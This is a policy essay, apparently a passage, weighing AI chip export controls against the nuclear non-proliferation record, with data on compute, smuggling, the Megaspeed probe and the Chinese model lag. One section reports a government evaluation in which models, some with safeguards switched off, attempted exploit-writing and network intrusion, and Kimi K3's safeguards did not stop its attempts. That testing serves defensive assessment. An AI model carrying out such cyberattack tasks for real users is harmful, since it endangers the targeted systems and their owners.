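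Other experts want to raise thresholds instead. Ansari cites a recommendation that the European Union raise its own from 10^25 to 10^26, because leading models use ever more computing. Our World in Data, drawing on estimates by Epoch AI, reports that the computing used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26.

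The two proposals suit different aims. A regulator that wants to watch only the leading models has to keep raising the threshold, while one that wants to catch a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering it. Non-proliferation requires lowering the threshold, because it aims to stop a capability from spreading, even to developers who are behind the leaders.

Companies could also set limits on something other than computing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of training. Loss should track ability more closely than computing does, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Inspectors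 would also have to get the loss figure from the developer, whereas they can estimate computing from outside the building by its electricity use.

### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use the term broadly, to include export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that governments and rich companies can easily afford to train them. As training gets cheaper, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, so governments that still tried to deny access would need increasingly draconian measures.

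They also think denial creates dangers of its own. If most applications relied on a few companies' models, attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread among machines that all ran Windows. Fewer researchers would have the deep access they need to study safety. A society that counted on keeping models away from attackers would also be badly prepared if one leaked.

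Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a society's ability to deal with harm and keep functioning. Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives examples. Governments could require better screening of synthetic biology orders and track dangerous materials, which would help against bioweapons whether or not the attacker used AI. They could also help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software before attackers do.

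In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but that governments could at least enforce it because bombs depend on enriched uranium. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck and adversaries can match leading models within months. They call chip controls "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, but think the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

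Advanced chips are physical and very few companies can make them, so the claim that AI lacks a bottleneck is too strong. But this bottleneck does not prevent some dangers, because it restricts who can train a leading model, not who can download a slightly older one that its developer has published.

Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A company can often fix a software flaw within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best. Almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear explosion, which is a large part of why governments chose denial for nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that denial might help contain a superintelligence, and that open models could make one harder to control. They consider that danger speculative, so people who think it likely have good reason to reject their advice.

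Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have a different objection. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. Supporters of chip controls can agree that hospitals and banks need their own AI rules, but those rules would not stop a foreign weapons programme from buying chips.

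### Is a delay enough?

Defenders of chip controls can accept much of this criticism, because a refusal may be worthwhile even if the buyer eventually gets the capability. Suppose controls leave a developer with one kth of the computing it would otherwise have, while the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. The developer reaches that ability later by:

delay in years = log k ÷ log r

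If controls cut a country's computing power tenfold, and the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, the controls delay the country by about 1.3 years. The delay is about 2.1 years if the need falls threefold a year, and about seven months if it falls fiftyfold.

The formula assumes that the developer learns about new algorithms as soon as anyone discovers them. The developer would wait longer if leading companies kept their methods secret, but much less time if it could download a comparable model. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail leading ones by a few months at most. If they are right, chip controls cannot delay access to most abilities by more than a few months, however few chips the developer has.

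Controls may also slow a rival's research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

A developer with the same staff but a tenth of the chips would progress at about 35 per cent of the speed (10^(−0.45)). The exponents are only one way of describing the relationship, but companies clearly think that chips still matter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). It would be very unlikely to spend so much if training runs below 10^26 operations were enough.

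The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that holding back a new model for a while can give defenders time to prepare, so they are closer to supporters of controls than their rejection of non-proliferation suggests. They worry that governments will rely on denying access and neglect everything else, and that the damage will be greater when a technical breakthrough makes training cheap.

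### Which nuclear rules carry over

Of the methods used to control nuclear material, cooperation between suppliers applies best to AI chips. Shared lists of controlled goods and consultation before a sale should work at least as well for chips as for nuclear goods, because so few companies can make the chips. Accounting for every chip also makes sense for clusters of many thousands. It will be less useful if a few hundred chips can soon do the same work, since inspectors could not find every cluster of that size.

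Under the 1994 principle, a supplier should sell only when it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation. This suits an order for 10,000 chips much better than a hospital's order for 16.

Fixed thresholds do not work for AI chips as they do for nuclear material. In the 1990s American officials had to keep raising their limits on computer performance, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), as ordinary computers got faster. The simplest bomb designs needed no more than a personal computer anyway. Regulators have to keep lowering a limit meant to catch a particular AI capability, which is worse for them because each reduction brings more harmless companies under the rules.

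The right to ask for supplied goods back does not extend to published model weights either, which are more like a bomb design than plutonium. Governments protect bomb designs mainly through secrecy.

President Ford's offer to sell reactor fuel instead of the plants that make it has a good equivalent in AI. A developer can let foreign customers use a model on its servers while keeping the weights and the chips. Customers get most of the civilian benefits, and the developer can cut off anyone who misuses the model. But innocent customers can lose access too, as they did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

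## Do controls slow the spread of technology?

It is hard to measure what export controls prevent, because a country that never built a bomb may not have wanted one or may have failed to buy the parts. The best evidence comes from countries that wanted a technology, had not agreed to give it up, and faced suppliers who refused to sell it.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970, and to fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 only seven countries had built a nuclear weapon or exploded a nuclear device. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

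The suppliers' guidelines can't explain why Kennedy's forecast failed, since the suppliers only began meeting in London in 1975. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and forecasters at the time tended to count countries that could build a bomb, such as Sweden and Canada, whether or not they were likely to.

The length of nuclear weapons projects is better evidence that controls slow the spread of technology. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) found that all seven countries that launched a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. Controls tightened over the same period, which is consistent with their causing delay. But Hymans mainly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists, and many of the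 later countries also had less industry to build on. Export controls probably account for some of the extra ten years, but nobody knows how much.

### Countries that had not agreed

Six countries did serious weapons-related work while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil did not, but they stopped largely because elected governments replaced military ones and the two countries agreed to inspect each other.

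France's refusal to supply a reprocessing plant set back Pakistan's plutonium programme but did not keep the country from a nuclear weapon. France had agreed to sell the plant in 1976, then backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was already working on enrichment with centrifuge designs stolen by A. Q. Khan, and it could probably have assembled a bomb by the late 1980s.

Treaty members that cheated did somewhat worse than states that stayed outside the treaty. Iraq's programme ended with the 1991 war and the inspections that followed, and Libya gave up in 2003 with crates of centrifuge parts it had never turned into a working plant, though North Korea succeeded. Membership made controls more effective because it gave inspectors a right to enter and the Security Council a violation to act on, neither of which existed for Pakistan.

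### Statistical studies of nuclear help

In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) found that countries were much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance from another country, meaning help with designing a weapon, a large supply of bomb-grade material, or help in building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. His estimates used yearly data on countries from 1951 to 2000 and accounted for factors such as a country's wealth and the threats it faced. France had given such assistance to Israel, the Soviet Union to China, and China to Pakistan.

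Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) argues that ordinary civilian trade is dangerous too. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that the recipients were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they had frequent military disputes. He argues that civilian projects train scientists and supply equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper to a government that later feels threatened.

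Kroenig's result suggests that suppliers can sell reactors fairly freely as long as they withhold fuel-cycle plants, which is roughly what the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. If Fuhrmann is right, this policy is riskier than it looks. Nicholas Miller disagrees with Fuhrmann. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to get weapons, partly because dependence on foreign suppliers exposes them to detection and sanctions.

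All three studies cover few cases, since fewer than ten countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period. Wanting a bomb may also lead a country to seek help, as when Israel turned to France, so the help and the bomb may share a cause that no data set records. Even if help makes success more likely, refusing it may not prevent success, because the buyer may find another seller, as Pakistan did.

### Why the treaty, alliances and denial are hard to separate

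South Korea began exploring nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 while negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials objected and hinted that both the financing of a power reactor and the alliance were at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

Within about a year, a treaty promise, a blocked purchase and a threatened security guarantee all pushed South Korea away from nuclear weapons. No statistical method can separate their effects, and much the same combination was at work in Taiwan. Countries that didn't want weapons were more likely to join the treaty, so comparing members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. Selection can also make controls look weaker than they are. Miller argued in an earlier article, *The Secret Success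 of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), that sanctions look ineffective because researchers study the countries that defied them and miss those that the threat deterred from ever starting a programme.

China has not promised by treaty to forgo advanced AI, and the United States does not offer it protection in return for restraint. American chip controls can therefore work only by denying China chips, and the nuclear record gives less reason for confidence that denial works on its own.

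### China's share of computing power

China has roughly a tenth of the computing power that the world has acquired for AI since 2022, including chips it made itself, while the United States has 72 per cent. These estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks customs records and domestic production. The estimates are based on where chips ended up, so they leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, a gap that the November 2026 rule is meant to narrow. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the two countries together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind leading models.

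Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, on Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The difference in computing power is much larger, because Huawei's best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100 of 2022. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same rated speed:

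880,000 (Huawei) ÷ 23 million (Nvidia) ≈ 4 per cent

Memory limits Huawei's AI chip production most. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and China makes little of it. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips don't use this memory. About 430,000 others depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

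Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But the think tank calculated that even 800,000 chips would provide only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 4 per cent in 2026, and that conclusion has held up well.

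### How many chips got through

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with about 140,000 as the middle figure (CNAS (2025) is the usual reference for this range). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer and higher estimate, and compares it with the institute's and with one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. In H100-equivalents, the middle estimates are:

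| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025, with 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Relies on CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and three times as much as all the H20 chips Nvidia sold there legally before the United States restricted them in April 2025. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

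These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The biggest unknown is how much diversion goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have made public cases involving a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have not yet ruled on most of these cases. Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, though it doesn't prove it.

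Leakage on this scale means that the controls have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but they may have reduced the number that got in. Companies later asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, several times the number that smugglers seem to have delivered in two years. Some of those requests may have been speculative, but they suggest a lot of demand that the black market had not met. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so buyers get fewer for their money.

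### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement abroad

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies channelling chips to China, shows how much an exporting country depends on others once its goods have left. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

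BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List in late November 2026, about 17 months after the visit. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). Democrats in Congress want to know whether anyone halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

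An exporter can refuse future sales on suspicion, but a government needs proof of a crime under its own law to punish someone on its territory, and breaking an American licence rule is not necessarily such a crime. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, as reported in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Police there found too little evidence to charge the former chief executive over suspected false declarations, though they warned her for giving inaccurate information and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

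Nobody has publicly established where the chips are. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. In Epoch AI's own model, it is possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). A nuclear operator with a gap in its accounts would have to explain it to IAEA inspectors under a treaty, whereas here the company under suspicion is paying for the count.

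The listing also came late. If a data centre did lose tens of thousands of chips in 2024, someone could have used them for much of their competitive life before BIS acted. Nvidia's own decision to stop selling had the quickest effect.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index. In November 2026, American senators cited a lag of six to nine months. That month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could be as long as nine months. Ahmed listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

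The gap looks tiny when it is expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent a month earlier, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Months are a more useful unit for judging a policy of delay. A small difference in test scores is compatible with a lag of many months, particularly when the leading models already answer most of the questions, and percentages can jump when one company releases a model.

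The observed lag is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. The American share since 2022 is about 7.2 times China's. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer with 7.2 times less of it should be behind by:

log 7.2 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.1 years, or 13 months

If the need falls only threefold a year, the answer is nearly two years. Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing whole countries, since several American companies share their country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese laboratories also rent chips abroad and learn from published research. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for their progress. Chip controls do not directly restrict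 knowledge that reaches China in these ways.

It is also unclear whether the controls cause the seven-month lag. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the October 2022 rule, so it doesn't show how long the lag was before the rule. Every model at the frontier since then has come from the United States. Britain, France and Japan could buy chips almost freely but produced none of these models, so money, talent and experience must also matter a great deal.

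### The Kimi K3 assessment

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it presented as comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, a researcher interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model so far. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes checked how well it could carry out cyberattacks and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release.

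In one test, models tried to write programs that exploit 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. In another, they attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
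| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, especially in the most dangerous skill. But it was well ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on the network and scored 24 per cent on the exploit test, compared with Kimi K3's 32 per cent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

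The testers called their results preliminary. They had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so the public versions would have refused more often. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

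For non-proliferation, though, one success may matter more than the average. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^22). The target would probably notice long before the 22nd attempt, but a poorly defended one might not.

Moonshot then published the model's weights on 27 July. From that day, any government or criminal group with enough hardware to run the model was no further behind than China. Woodward and Rogoyski say the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s. That is far more than a home computer has, but a small fraction of the 760 or so H100s that the November 2026 rule allows a data centre to provide to Chinese customers.

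Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, and the British institute reported that the gap in cyber skills shrank during the year (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The four-month figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, which should hold as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best work.

### Self-sufficiency or time?

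Critics of chip controls say they push China to build the chips it can no longer buy, as India built the Param supercomputer after the United States refused it a more powerful Cray. Some evidence supports this. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, after the United States tightened controls on the H20 (Epoch AI). Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Chinese customers would probably have bought fewer Huawei chips if they could have bought Nvidia's.

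Supporters reply that Huawei is selling more mainly because it has less competition, and that it still can't meet demand. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, argues that controls on chipmaking equipment prevent Chinese companies from producing AI chips at scale. It also expects Beijing to guarantee demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sells (IFP). Later events partly support this. The Bureau of Industry and Security eased its restrictions on H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. China had also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, so American controls are not the only reason it wants self-sufficiency.

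Much of this argument confuses refusing to sell China finished chips with refusing to sell it the equipment and memory needed to make them. The first gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, whom the second leaves them unable to supply. The United States would do worst by withholding chips while China could still buy the tools to make them. Something like this happened in the summer of 2023, when Chinese companies stocked up on chipmaking machines before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect.

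Controls could also delay a country now and make it self-sufficient sooner. Suppose that without controls China would buy foreign chips until 2036, when its own became as good, and that with controls it would have a fifth as many chips but catch up in 2032. The controls would hold China back for the six years to 2032, but suppliers would lose the four years of influence after that. People who expect AI to become decisive or extremely dangerous before 2032 should favor this trade, while those who expect a competition lasting decades have more reason to oppose it.

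To measure the two effects, researchers would need to compare chips that the United States denies to China with similar chips that it still sells, before and after October 2022. If denial speeds up self-sufficiency, Chinese manufacturers should have gained on foreign leaders faster in the denied products. The comparison would have to account for subsidies, because Beijing gives the most money to the industries it considers most important, which are also the ones Washington is most likely to restrict. It would also have to treat chips and chipmaking equipment separately. Nobody appears to have done this convincingly yet, and the policy has changed so often that there are few long, stable periods to study.

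A cruder test will be possible sooner. If controls mainly cause delay, Huawei's output should fall towards 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, as Epoch AI projects. If they mainly speed up self-sufficiency, that share should rise well above the present 4 per cent. Huawei's total output also matters, because Nvidia is growing so fast that Huawei could double its production every year without increasing its share.
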